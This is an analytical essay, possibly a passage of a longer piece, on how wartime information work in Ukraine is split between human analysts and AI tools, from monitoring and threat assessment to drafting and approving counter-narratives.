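# The division of labour between analysts and machines in wartime information analysis

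## How hostile information is tracked and answered in wartime

Wartime information analysis means following what people read and hear about a war, judging which messages come from a hostile source and may do harm, and deciding whether to answer them. Governments, armies, newsrooms and private firms do parts of it. In her foreword to *Platform regulation, disinformation and FIMI in Ukraine* by Avdieieva, Horbyk and colleagues (2026), Maja Cappello traces the problem to the Spanish-American War of 1898, when film-makers restaged battles in studios with scale models for audiences too new to cinema to recognise the fakes. Since then the amount of material has grown enormously, and software has taken on a growing share of the work. Ukraine, under full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, is the main case today.

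The information environment is everything a population reads, hears and watches about a conflict, together with the channels that carry it. Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the EU's name for hostile conduct inside that environment. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm, defines FIMI in its fourth threat report as a pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour that may damage values, procedures or political processes (EEAS, 2026). Most of this behaviour is legal. The definition depends on conduct rather than truth, so it covers a network of fake accounts that pushes an accurate quotation out of context but excludes a citizen who repeats a falsehood in good faith.

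### One rumour, eight steps

In an invented example, an anonymous Telegram channel named after a Ukrainian region posts at six in the evening that a brigade has fled its positions outside a town and that the front is collapsing. An attached map shows the Russian line several kilometres too far west. By midnight, dozens of accounts have copied the post, and a video has appeared of a weeping soldier begging his comrades to go home.

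*Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), by the European External Action Service and Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, describes "mapaganda", the use of maps that exaggerate Russian gains. It also describes a network called ZOV, whose 68 websites and 40 Telegram channels pose as local outlets in Ukrainian regions and cities. According to Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare*, the detection firm Sensity AI found more than 1,000 synthetic videos, some of them telling troops that resistance is futile.

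The first step is collection. People list the channels to monitor, and software collects new posts from them around the clock. Nobody will notice a rumour early unless its channel is on the list. Collection also depends on access to platform data. EEAS recorded 88% of its 2025 material on X and gave easier access to X's data as one reason; most other large platforms restrict such access. A count of hostile posts therefore partly reflects where analysts are able to look.

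Software then translates the post, drops exact copies, tags the names of the town and the brigade, and scores the tone. A person checks what the software handles badly, such as slang, or a soldiers' channel that quotes the rumour to mock it. Tone scores deserve some suspicion. *Monitoring of the information field regarding disinformation* (USCC), a Ukrainian centre's running survey of talk about mobilisation, assesses the mood with a single "net sentiment rate". *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues, 2024), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, argues that emotion is too complex for one scale from negative to positive.

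The third step groups posts into narratives, which are recurring stories that link separate claims and give them one meaning. Software clusters texts with similar wording or content, so the map, the weeping soldier and some older posts about desertion end up together. An analyst then decides whether they tell one story and, if so, names it. The CCD did this with material on Ukraine's bid to join the EU and identified four groups, one of them built on the claim that the EU prolongs the war to weaken Russia. The steps so far are all monitoring, which means collecting, translating, sorting and flagging content without judging how to respond.

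The fourth step is threat assessment, a judgement of who is behind a message, how much harm it may do and whether it warrants action. Software can show that forty accounts posted the map within the same minute, and it can test the video for signs of synthesis. Ukrinform's *Russia spreading fake TikTok videos to promote narrative* reports that the CCD ran detection tools on TikTok clips in which supposed passers-by call the war senseless, and concluded that the clips were entirely AI-made. CCD analysts also connected two families of Telegram channels by spotting the same contact bot in both.

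The most important fact about the rumour, whether the brigade is still there, is not in the posts, so somebody has to ring the brigade and ask. If the line has moved, a confident denial will probably do more damage than the rumour did. The likely harm also depends on local circumstances, such as whether the town has one road out and how many people would try to use it at once.

Strategic response begins at the fifth step, proposing responses. It involves choosing whether to answer, with what aim, to which audience, through whom and when. The state could stay silent and let a small rumour fade. It could ask Telegram to remove the channel, have the brigade's commander speak to local radio, or warn the next town along the front to expect a similar story, which practitioners call prebunking. Software can list such options and retrieve earlier cases, and some commercial systems already recommend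 a course of action. A person has to weigh considerations that may not appear in any dataset. For example, film of the brigade in its trenches would quickly refute the rumour, but it would also show Russian gunners where the trenches are.

The next step is to draft a response, often a counter-narrative, which is a message meant to weaken a hostile narrative by correcting it, reframing it or offering another account. A language model can produce a text in a minute, in five languages and three lengths. A press officer checks that the text is true, that it doesn't reveal military positions and that it doesn't spread the rumour by repeating it too vividly. Ukraine already uses generative tools for related work. Padalko, in *AI for freedom*, mentions subtitled speeches, visuals adapted for foreign audiences, and Victoria Shi, the Foreign Ministry's synthetic spokesperson, who delivers scripted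 statements in several languages.

The seventh step is approval and release. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, so a correction waits until the duty officer has read it. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene, so a correction goes out immediately, along with any mistake in it. Kohanets's *Russia Scales Up Disinformation Operations with AI, New Report Shows* describes a typical release, the CCD's public dismissal of a Russian story that Ukrainian drones were deliberately hunting civilians in the Belgorod region. Some releases go to platforms instead of the public. USCC's *Strategic objectives of information influence* reports that Ukrainian analysts, working with the CCD, the Security Service and the Interior Ministry, submitted about 200 channels and accounts for blocking between November 2025 and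 May 2026.

The last step is to measure the effect. Software counts views of the correction and new mentions of the rumour. It is much harder to establish whether people in the town believed the correction and stayed off the road because of it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that a commercial campaign can track engagement through to sales, whereas a military one has trouble quantifying what its audience did or refrained from doing. They also warn that analysts tend to choose the indicators that are easiest to obtain. The results lengthen the list of channels to watch in the first step.

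### Where monitoring ends and strategy begins

Assessment comes after monitoring, which ends when an analyst receives a flagged narrative, and before strategy, which begins when somebody chooses what to do about it. People disagree about whether assessment belongs with monitoring or strategy, because it involves both measurement and decision. Counting how many accounts posted the map within a minute is measurement, similar to the sorting done in monitoring. Judging whether the posting warrants action is a decision about where a state should use its attention and credibility, and sometimes its power to silence people.

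If a soldier's wife writes that her husband has had no relief for months and that the position is lost, her words may be nearly identical to those of a hostile channel. She may be wrong, or she may be the best-informed person in the discussion. In July 2026, deputy CCD director Anahit Khoperia presented a study of the EU accession debate whose main goal was to separate legitimate discussion from covert foreign influence (Ukraine Media Center, *Russia is using every available manipulation technique to cast doubt*, 2026). According to the study, Russian actors try to plant their framing in real domestic arguments about corruption and reform. Once local people repeat it without knowing its origin, the wording of a post is weak evidence of who started it.

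Official doctrine doesn't settle where analysis ends and response begins. NATO makes one command group function, strategic communications, responsible both for understanding the information environment across all relevant audiences and for using actions, images and words, based on that understanding, to inform and influence attitudes and behaviour in pursuit of a desired end state. The EEAS framework likewise combines a workflow for analysis with one for choosing countermeasures, and a separate report on its activities, EEAS (2026), describes a new internal hub that turns data analysis into early warnings and coordinated responses. Institutions have good reason to link analysis closely to response, since an assessment that nobody acts on is of little use. But a close link also makes it easier for a state to act on a machine's flag without anyone having clearly decided to do so.

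In January 2024, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote that evaluating audiences remains the analyst's duty, and that AI tools serve as a "force multiplier" rather than replace the analyst. They also asked that analysts be able to see how a tool arrived at a given graph. The models of early 2024 were much weaker than today's, so this division of labour may have reflected the limits of those models as much as any principle.

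### Who does the work in Ukraine

According to Ukrainian Prism's *FIMI as part of Russian war machine*, Ukraine set up two specialised agencies in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. One was the CCD, a working body of the National Security and Defense Council, which coordinates security policy. Padalko describes the CCD's duties as analysing threats, producing daily briefs and coordinating responses between agencies. The other, the Centre for Strategic Communication and Information Security, has the public-facing role of shaping the state's messages and promoting media literacy. Of the eight steps, the CCD mainly handles assessment and the other centre mainly handles drafting and release, though the CCD also publishes rebuttals under its own name.

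Outside the state, the newsroom Texty uses AI to help monitor roughly 1,000 Russian sites and Telegram channels and publishes weekly trends. The watchdogs Detector Media and VoxUkraine have used their earlier fact-checking and monitoring work to build machine-learning classifiers that track false claims across languages and platforms. A network of regional journalists, backed by the EU Delegation, looks for and debunks manipulation about EU–Ukraine relations. EEAS's *Quarterly Monitoring Report on Pro-Russian Disinformation Targeting EU–Ukraine Relations* (2026) collects the network's findings.

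Osavul, LetsData, Open Minds and Mantis Analytics supply many of the automated systems. Padalko writes that these systems scan millions of online items a day and flag coordinated activity, deepfakes and new hostile narratives, and that some of the firms work directly with the government and the Security Council. She values this range of actors because it keeps the state from monopolising verification. That seems right, although newsrooms and ministries that rely on similar tools may miss the same things. She also claims that real-time coordination lets agencies dismantle falsehoods before they spread, but she gives no measurements to support this.

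### How much there is to track

EEAS detected 540 FIMI incidents in 2025. Ukraine was the most frequent target, with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107, Moldova with 94 and Germany with 71. An incident is an operation that may involve many posts. The 540 incidents comprised about 43,000 pieces of content from 10,500 channels and websites. EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, but noted signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

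A year earlier, EEAS had counted more than 500 incidents, almost 70,000 items and 38,000 channels, according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation by hostile states a 'threat to democracies'*. Incidents then rose a little while items and channels fell steeply, so these numbers don't show a surge, even though EEAS writes that attacks grew in frequency and intensity. Neither year's count is complete, because EEAS cautions that it works from a selective sample and doesn't cover all regions or languages.

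Analysts must sort through far more raw traffic than the catalogue of incidents contains. USCC counted 2.5 million mentions of mobilisation and related subjects between 1 February and 15 March 2026, close to 60,000 a day, from about a million authors. Most of those authors are presumably ordinary Ukrainians, since the count includes every post, comment and repost. The CCD found 244,000 publications about EU accession, with 1.39 billion views, between January 2025 and May 2026, and saw signs of inauthentic behaviour in some 2,700 sources. Over the same months, EEAS investigated around 80 incidents on the same theme, aimed at audiences in the EU and beyond. The Gaze's *NATO StratCom COE Uncovers Russia’s Multi-Layered Propaganda System* reports that the NATO centre in Riga analysed more than 3.6 million Telegram posts, 69,000 official publications and over 500 hours of television for a study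 of Russian propaganda.

The use of AI has grown much faster than the number of incidents. EEAS found it in 147 cases in 2025, or 27% of the total, up from 41 the year before. According to Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, Russian and Chinese networks have used such tools since 2022 at the latest, and the Russian networks mostly use tools available on the open market. But European fact-checkers' figures show that the AI-made share of disinformation fell by three percentage points from January to February 2026, though the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) still calls the number of such items high.

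Much of this output reaches hardly anyone. EEAS describes most AI-made material of 2025 as low in quality and short of real engagement. Operation Overload, a network aligned with Russia, released more than 700 videos that year, many of which an average viewer could recognise as fake. Another network, Portal Kombat, published about 10,000 articles a day, perhaps less for human readers than for language models. Storm-1516 is the only operation that EEAS credits with breaking into authentic public debate. Its items typically draw between 5,000 and 4 million views, and *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) cites a count by the monitoring firm NewsGuard of 274 million views for 34 false claims about France and Germany. The volume of material is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Because such material is easy to produce, it adds much more to what analysts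 must sort than to what they must answer. The hard part is identifying which items need an answer in the hours before a story like the one about the brigade takes hold.

Both sides of the current dispute accept machines in the first three steps. One side would leave assessment, the choice of response and the writing of counter-narratives to people. The other would also have machines assess threats, propose responses and draft counter-narratives, with people supervising.

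## The case for limiting machines to monitoring

*The Role of AI in the Battle Against Disinformation*, which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence published in February 2022, limits machines mostly to monitoring. Juršėnas, Karlauskas and colleagues (2022) wrote that AI could play "only a supporting role", by processing large amounts of information and detecting what needed further attention. They wanted software to collect, clean, sort and translate material, and to track hostile narratives that an analyst had already defined. They also wanted it to look for bots and synthetic images, which helps with assessment, but they left the judgement to the analyst.

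Juršėnas and colleagues based their case on the software of the time. It had no general model of how the world works, so an image classifier could report a train in the sky. It also lacked common sense, which made it poor at checking facts, testing a text for consistency and understanding metaphor or coded language. Their survey came nine months before ChatGPT and included language models such as BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). They thought machines would need theoretical breakthroughs to match people at making decisions. They expected the division of labour to stay much the same for two to five years, a period that ends in February 2027 at the latest.

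Later reports from the Centre go beyond this limit. Like the first, they give their authors' views and not NATO policy. In January 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues still put the analyst in charge, but they listed content generation among the tools for planning and running a campaign, and they wanted language models to start assessing the intent of messages. The emphasis had changed further by April 2026, when Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia wrote in *Beyond Spam Bots* that the tempo of AI-driven disinformation "exceeds human response capacity". They urged Western governments to build their own AI systems, under suitable governance, for work that includes spreading counter-narratives. They don't mention the 2022 limit or argue against it.

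Some practitioners still think machines should be limited to monitoring. For *From Trust to Truth*, Solopova (2025) interviewed a small group of fact-checkers, developers and officials in Ukraine and Germany. The German fact-checkers called AI a supportive tool and kept the final judgement for people. VoxUkraine's team tried several times to define a task they would hand to an AI agent but couldn't find one. An official at Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council said AI tools help with preliminary analysis, after which officials return to primary sources. She also acknowledged a role for AI in drafting letters to foreign partners, so even cautious institutions don't always limit AI to monitoring.

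The software has changed so much that its weaknesses in 2022 can no longer justify limiting machines to monitoring. Supporters of the limit give four other reasons.

### Intent and context lie outside the text

A threat assessment depends partly on the sender's intent and on how the message will affect the people who receive it. A soldier's wife and a hostile channel can post the same sentence with opposite aims. A system that has only the text cannot tell which of them posted it, so it cannot judge the threat.

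*Countering AI-powered disinformation through national regulation*, a January 2025 paper by Marushchak, Petrov and the CCD's deputy head, Khoperiya, gives five criteria for recognising AI-powered disinformation: an AI system made or spread it, it contains deceptive elements, its sender intends harm, it is disruptive, and it constitutes interference. The sender's intention does not appear in the post, and disruption depends on what readers do next. VoxUkraine's fact-checkers also described limits to automation, telling Solopova that AI tools handle the easy cases, which take people little effort anyway, but fail on the difficult ones.

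But human analysts can't determine intent from a text either. They infer it from conduct, which software is good at tracking. Juršėnas and colleagues describe a method in which a program records each account's actions, such as posts, shares and likes, in order. It then looks for the longest sequence that several accounts have in common. Independent users rarely produce long matching sequences, so an unusually long one suggests a single operator, and grouping the matching accounts can expose a network. The method doesn't require anyone to interpret what the accounts post. It also suits the EU's definition of FIMI, which is based on conduct. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia likewise recommend shifting the focus from the content of posts to coordination between accounts.

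This answer works well where there is an operator to find. It helps much less once local people repeat a story in good faith, and it can't supply facts that nobody has entered into the system. But an analyst who hasn't rung the brigade lacks those facts too, and once somebody has rung, a language model can take the reply into account. The argument shows that people must find out what the posts leave out, but it is a weaker reason to exclude machines from the assessment that follows. Whether machines do that assessment well has to be measured.

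### A public answer commits the state

When a ministry denies that a brigade has fled, it asserts a fact on the state's authority. Soldiers, residents and allies act on the denial. If it proves false, they will discount the next one. Somebody must be able to explain the denial afterwards and bear the consequences. Nobody can discipline a program or make it resign, so a person must decide whether and how the state responds.

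NATO doctrine reflects the first premise. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues note that NATO's psychological operations use true information that the audience can attribute to NATO or to a consenting ally, partner nation or organisation. An answer can also do harm without being false. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia warn that aggressive removal of content may feed conspiracy theories, and that promoting trusted voices can turn them into targets. Marushchak and colleagues propose dividing the work accordingly, with platforms leading on algorithms for early detection and the state leading on strategic communication and "strategic silence", the deliberate choice not to respond.

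The media regulator for Berlin and Brandenburg has already dealt with a small civilian case in which, according to Solopova, a fact-checking site published an obviously false claim because it had relied on AI to edit its material. The publisher still had a duty to check that material, because German law obliges media organisations to trace and justify their conclusions. The regulator can prohibit the faulty passage.

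The best reply to the accountability argument is that responsibility attaches to whoever releases a text, and it need not matter who or what wrote it. Ministers answer for every word of speeches that other people drafted. The argument therefore requires a human to approve a statement's release, but it allows a machine to suggest the statement and draft it. Also, if a correction waits in a queue until the road is full of cars, the state has in effect chosen silence, and nobody has taken responsibility for that choice.

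The comparison with speechwriters is imperfect because a minister can ask a speechwriter where a claim came from. CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, told Solopova that readers must trust its procedures even more than its conclusions, because it will make mistakes and has to show what went wrong. The Berlin broadcaster RBB complained that ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. Good records of the prompt, the sources and the draft would solve part of this problem, but only for a signatory who had time to read them.

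### What the rules on AI require

Existing rules favour having a responsible person but don't specify which decisions that person must take. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, who worked from the June 2023 draft, described an exclusion for military purposes. They point out that the Act binds EU member states but not NATO as an organisation. Marushchak and colleagues note that it won't bind Ukraine until Ukraine joins the EU. A wartime centre that tracks hostile narratives can therefore operate almost entirely outside the Act.

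The EU's AI Act excludes only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it still applies when a newsroom or culture ministry in the EU uses the same tool for civilian work. Anyone who then publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This provision allows machines to draft text, but it doesn't address the earlier decision whether to respond. For military work outside the Act, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues recommend voluntarily following the EU's ethics guidelines, which begin with human agency and oversight.

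NATO's principles of responsible use, which the allies adopted in 2021, address some of the same issues for armed forces. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Applied to information work, they imply that a named person answers for a release, that analysts can reconstruct why the system flagged a post, and that staff can switch the system off. They don't reserve any particular decision for a person, so an army could let software propose a counter-narrative, or even publish one under supervision, and still claim to respect all six.

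The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for training that guards against automation bias, and for safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Weapons are its example of a high-consequence use. A false official statement about which road is safe could also kill people, but the declaration does not settle whether using a system to draft such statements is a high-consequence use.

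### Proposals shape the decision

One argument for limiting machines to monitoring is that a system that proposes responses takes over part of the decision, even when a person formally has the final word and signs every release. For example, a duty officer might open the system at two in the morning and find three ranked drafts denying a rumour, with the top one highlighted. The list doesn't include staying silent or phoning the brigade. The officer has only a few minutes and no other plan, so picks one of the three drafts after the software has already excluded most of the alternatives.

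Some newsrooms already try to guard against this. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, told Solopova that journalists should be able to verify material themselves before they consult an AI tool, so that its verdict doesn't bias them. Detector Media wants as little AI-written explanation as possible, because its analysts prefer to interpret findings themselves. Under CORRECTIV's "six-eye principle", three people check independently. CORRECTIV hasn't decided whether an AI tool could replace the third person or only be added as a fourth checker. Adding it as a fourth might catch errors but wouldn't save reviewers any time.

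Human advisers also shape decisions. A staff officer who brings a general three options has left out others, perhaps out of habit or ambition. Software could add to the list by retrieving an earlier case in which silence worked, and RBB describes it as an extra check on the errors that tired people make. It also helps if the duty officer writes down a preferred response before opening the machine's list, so that the list serves as a second opinion.

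Monitoring shapes decisions too, because an analyst sees only what the software passes on. This is a more awkward difficulty for defenders of the limit. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues cite objections, from a study of NATO's communications in Afghanistan, that staff relied too heavily on dashboards and statistics at the expense of human contact. Those tools only reported, yet they still drew attention away from what they didn't measure. To justify stopping at monitoring, defenders must also claim that proposing an action steers people more strongly than flagging a post. That is plausible, since a proposal directs what people do as well as what they look at, but only experiments on how people defer to machines can establish it.

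### Domestic critics can resemble the enemy

A system that ranks threats needs a standard of what is threatening, and in wartime that standard starts from the enemy's narratives. Those narratives draw on real grievances, so citizens who share the grievances write things that resemble hostile content, and the system ranks their writing as a high threat. If officials act on the ranking, for instance by asking a platform to block a channel, they silence lawful criticism. Officials embarrassed by the criticism have little reason to look for the mistake.

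Juršėnas and colleagues warn that algorithms may disproportionately flag particular political, religious or ethnic groups. They also explain how innocent people can look like bots. Activists and campaigning politicians post about as often as automated accounts, while people who guard their privacy often have random digits in their usernames and no face in their profile picture. They describe no case in which a state used such a tool against its critics, so the argument rests on a possible mechanism rather than recorded abuse.

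A government could also widen the standard deliberately. Solopova is concerned that political parties could manipulate a media regulator in a democracy as young as Ukraine's. She wants any Ukrainian law against disinformation not to follow the "foreign agent" laws in Russia, Belarus and Georgia. A threat-ranking system would help a party with such aims because it could cover every public channel at once.

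Ukrainian law gives officials considerable discretion. Marushchak and colleagues note that the Constitution permits legal restrictions on speech in the interests of national security, and that the CCD's founding regulation extends its task to preventing attempts to manipulate public opinion. Yet Ukrainian law contains no clear definition of disinformation. The Law on Information makes completeness and accuracy a basic principle but sets no criteria for either. Criminal law covers narrower acts, such as knowingly false bomb warnings and propaganda for war, and people can go to court to refute false information about themselves. Marushchak and colleagues defend a Law on Countering Disinformation as an emergency measure, provided it respects freedom of speech, but they also call on Ukraine to define disinformation.

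Media respondents told Solopova that they doubted Ukraine's Law on Media, in force since 31 March 2023, would have real consequences, and that the responsibility of media for deliberate disinformation remained vague. In January 2025 Ukraine still had no law on AI. Marushchak and colleagues hope that adopting the EU's Digital Services Act will let users appeal when a platform removes their posts, but an appeal would come after the removal and wouldn't reveal that a government system had flagged the author.

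Human rights law sets a firmer condition. Marushchak and colleagues quote a UN commentary under which a state that restricts expression must demonstrate "in specific and individualized fashion the precise nature of the threat", and show that its action is necessary and proportionate. A high classifier score can't meet that test, because it only shows that a post resembles others. An official has to be able to explain what the channel did and why a milder measure wouldn't have been enough. Yet Marushchak and colleagues also favour detecting messages before they spread, and see promise in a proposal to slow the sharing of suspected messages until a check clears them. This would let a machine restrict speech before any person had looked at it.

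Defenders of automated assessment can reply that people write the standard and hold the power to block. States treated critics as enemies long before they had software, and outsiders can test a published criterion more easily than an officer's hunch. A German interior ministry official told Solopova that the government must disclose its use of AI to detect disinformation and explain what it monitors. Searching for coordination also avoids judging opinions. Juršėnas and colleagues say it won't produce false alarms about busy activists, which seems too confident, since supporters of a real campaign may paste the same text at the same hour. Limiting machines to monitoring wouldn't remove the danger, because a state that collects and sorts what its citizens write about mobilisation already has a means of surveillance.

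Automation increases the number of possible errors. One Ukrainian official told Solopova that a tool must be 95% accurate before the government uses it to monitor the information space. At that accuracy, a system judging 60,000 posts a day, roughly the Ukrainian traffic about mobilisation, would misjudge 3,000 of them. A team of analysts reads far too few posts to make that many mistakes. The number of people harmed would depend on how many of the errors involved lawful critics and whether anyone checked before acting.

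### What the position has to show

Those who would keep machines out of threat assessment must show that machines misjudge threats more often, or more harmfully, than analysts with the same context and time. They must also show that citizens are safer when machines don't rank threats at all than when machines rank them and the state publishes its criteria, has a person examine each case and allows appeals.

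For strategy, the accountability argument alone justifies only human approval before release. To bar machines from drafting and proposing as well, advocates need evidence that people approve what the system offers even when it is wrong, and that having them decide before they see its proposal doesn't fix the problem. If Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia are right about the tempo of hostile operations, some rumours will do their damage before a person has written a reply, so advocates must also show that a faster system's errors would do more harm than the delay.

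Finally, an office must be able to apply the limit. Software has to put flagged posts in some order, and ordering them by likely harm is a form of threat assessment. Defenders of the limit would have to show that a simpler order, such as by how fast a story is spreading, still brings dangerous items to an analyst in time.

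## The case for extending machines into strategy

Supporters of a larger role for machines argue that people can't assess a false claim and write an answer quickly enough. Hostile content has become easy to make and quick to spread, and an answer does most good if it arrives before people come to believe the claim. Using machines only for monitoring speeds up the early steps but not the assessment or the writing, so the answer still comes late.

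The rumour about the brigade was posted at six in the evening. Suppose that finding and sorting the posts once took three hours, and that assessing the rumour, choosing a response, drafting it and getting it signed takes another four. The correction would then go out at one in the morning. If software cuts the first three hours to three minutes, it goes out just after ten, and better monitoring can save at most three more minutes. An office that wants to answer by eight has to shorten the later steps, and supporters think only machines can shorten them enough.

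Anton Tarasyuk, co-founder of the Kyiv firm Mantis Analytics, said in a 2023 interview (Noubel, *The role of AI in Russia's invasion of Ukraine*) that "only AI can effectively combat AI", because no human mind works at the required speed. His firm sells such software, and he gave no measurements to support the claim.

### Cheap attacks and early answers

Few people dispute that hostile content is now cheap to produce. Padalko writes in *AI for freedom* that generative systems make text, audio and video at negligible cost and fit them to particular languages and regions. But this content is a burden only if somebody has to answer it, and most of it finds no audience. According to StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, the 34 false claims that NewsGuard traced to Storm-1516 appeared over a little more than a year. That is fewer than three a month, which a small press office could answer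 by hand.

However, that count was only possible afterwards. At six in the evening, nobody knows whether the post about the brigade will be one of the few that spread. No press office would pay people to draft answers to fifty rumours and then throw most of them away. Machine drafting might help, because the office could have all fifty answers ready and use only the ones it needs as it sees which rumours grow.

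Some evidence, mostly from Community Notes on the platform X, supports the claim that early answers work better. Volunteers propose short, sourced notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared posts that received a note with estimates of how they would have spread without one. Notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies. The absolute reduction was largest when a note appeared soon after the post, or on a post that was already getting a lot of engagement.

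This finding concerns reach. An early note prevents more views partly because more views are still to come, which would be true even if early and late corrections persuaded each reader equally well. The evidence on reach is also mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one research team that first estimated a 61% drop in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement. Another study in the same review found that users gained followers and likes after one of their posts received a note. A note appears directly under the false post, whereas a ministry correcting a hostile Telegram channel has to publish elsewhere and hope that the same people see it.

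In war the better argument for speed may be that people act on rumours straight away. Tarasyuk recalls a rumour from early in the full-scale invasion, presumably of Russian origin, that agents were painting marks on streets to guide Russian artillery. People went out looking for the marks, and anyone they connected with one could get into trouble. A correction the next morning would have come too late for someone whose neighbours had caught them with a tin of paint the night before. But the fastest answer is not necessarily the best one, because a machine's reply within a minute is only a guess if nobody has yet rung the brigade.

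### Where the delay moves

Community Notes also offers a large test of whether machines answer faster than people, because X has let AI systems propose notes since September 2025. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on the platform from November 2025 to January 2026, and it published 1,614 notes. On the 814 posts that received both AI and human notes, 66% of the human notes came first.

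The machine was late because X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it as misleading, while people could write a note as soon as they noticed the post. The delay probably reduced the share of the machine's notes that qualified for public display, because late notes collect fewer ratings. That share was 13%, compared with 18% for human notes, although raters who had judged every note on a post scored the machine's higher. A state that let machines draft only after a person had flagged something could lose time in the same way.

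By June 2026 machines were often the first to propose a Community Note on a post on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI writer that X's own staff built. On posts where other writers, human or machine, also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time, excluding notes that their writers later deleted. It wrote 52% of the notes that X showed to the public. These figures come from X itself, and the comparison is with volunteers, who write when they choose, so a press office with a night shift might be considerably faster than they are.

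The same figures complicate the premise about slow steps, because once drafting is quick, the ratings that decide whether a note appears become the scarce resource. Miller and colleagues report that a note needs about ten ratings to be shown, and that 54% of the notes still awaiting a verdict had fewer. They therefore built much of the system to save raters' time. One model predicts which posts are worth a note, others reject weak drafts, and another monitors early ratings and deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed. X also limits how many notes each AI writer may submit, based on its hit rate, which counts successes minus failures. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. With these controls, the writer produced its 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of the ratings.

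A wartime press office has one or two people who can sign a statement, and they can't rate drafts by the thousand. If software gives them forty drafts a night instead of four, their review becomes the bottleneck. The supporters are right that faster monitoring leaves the later steps slow. But machine drafting doesn't shorten the phone call to the brigade, and it saves less time than the simple argument implies unless something also decides which drafts deserve a person's attention, which is itself a threat assessment.

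### Machines that propose

Supporters disagree about how much strategic work machines should do. The most modest proposal is for a machine to list options and a person to choose among them. Yayboke, in *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports this for American influence operations abroad. He would use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little instruction. Some agents would map the websites and accounts that matter to a foreign audience, and people would check the list. Others would collect and filter what those sources publish, summarise it for commanders, and suggest when and where to send a message. Yayboke thinks agents can write the message too, but he wants people to have control at several points. He is chief operating officer of an AI company, FilterLabs.AI, so he may have a commercial interest.

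The Ukrainian firm LetsData already sells recommendations of this kind. Its co-founder Ksenia Iliuk explains the system in Kertai's *5 Q's with Ksenia Iluik, Co-founder of LetsData*. Models trained on past bot campaigns scan millions of posts a day for unusual patterns, such as the same hashtag spreading across unrelated accounts, or fifty new Facebook accounts appearing at once from one internet address. When the system finds one, it generates an alert and a report that recommends steps such as flagging the false content, issuing a public clarification and engaging with the affected audience. Human experts guide the training, validate the output and confirm that an alert is relevant and that the client can act on it, and the client then decides what to do.

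Listed like that, the recommendations are generic enough that an experienced press officer would think of them without help. Their value depends on how well the report fits them to the case. Iliuk's example of success is commercial. Fraudsters in Vietnam advertised a fake version of an American company's AI product before the real one launched, and the company shut the campaign down after a warning from LetsData. The company knew that its product had not launched, but a ministry that hears its brigade has fled may not know whether the story is true.

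The other well-known Ukrainian systems stop at an earlier stage, at least as outsiders describe them. *How Ukraine uses AI to fight Russian information operations* (Global Governance Institute, 2024) describes Mantis Analytics as using language models to find narratives and display them on a timeline, so officials can see when a story began and how it developed. Osavul's software detects accounts that coordinate while posing as independent, which gives analysts a clue to who is behind a message. Mantis's timeline is a form of monitoring, and Osavul's detection supports threat assessment. Neither description includes a machine that chooses or writes a response, so Tarasyuk's claim about AI combating AI goes well beyond what his product appears to have done at the time.

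The evidence for all three firms is thin. Iliuk is the source for what LetsData's system does and how well it works, and Tarasyuk is the source for the need for speed. Padalko and the Global Governance Institute have no product to sell, but they describe the systems without testing them. The Institute writes that such software lets the truth reach an audience before the Russian narrative does, but gives no figures for how often that happens.

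Armed forces are interested in machines that help with planning. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) list a NATO research group on military uses of language models and a study that used the models to generate and compare courses of action for an operation. This work concerns military planning in general. Johansson and Riihonen favour using models to assist operators, under human control. They noticed that Microsoft's Copilot, then running on a 2023 model, gave different answers to the same questions on different days.

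The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports on a list of equipment that US Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years, including planning tools for influence work. In one, AI agents would act as the members of a planning team, thinking up campaigns and testing them on simulated individuals and groups. The command also wants models of entire societies for its planners to experiment on. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that a planner who relies on AI to understand an unfamiliar country will probably hear what he wants to hear. A simulated society could mislead planners in the same way, since a campaign might succeed in it only because the model reflects their assumptions.

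### Machines that draft

Under a bolder proposal, the machine writes the answer and a person approves it. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) supports this for the American military. It describes uses in analysis, planning operations, drafting and testing messages, and judging whether the messages worked. RAND calls the technology "a tool, not the answer", and says it does more to strengthen influence staff's existing abilities than to give them new ones.

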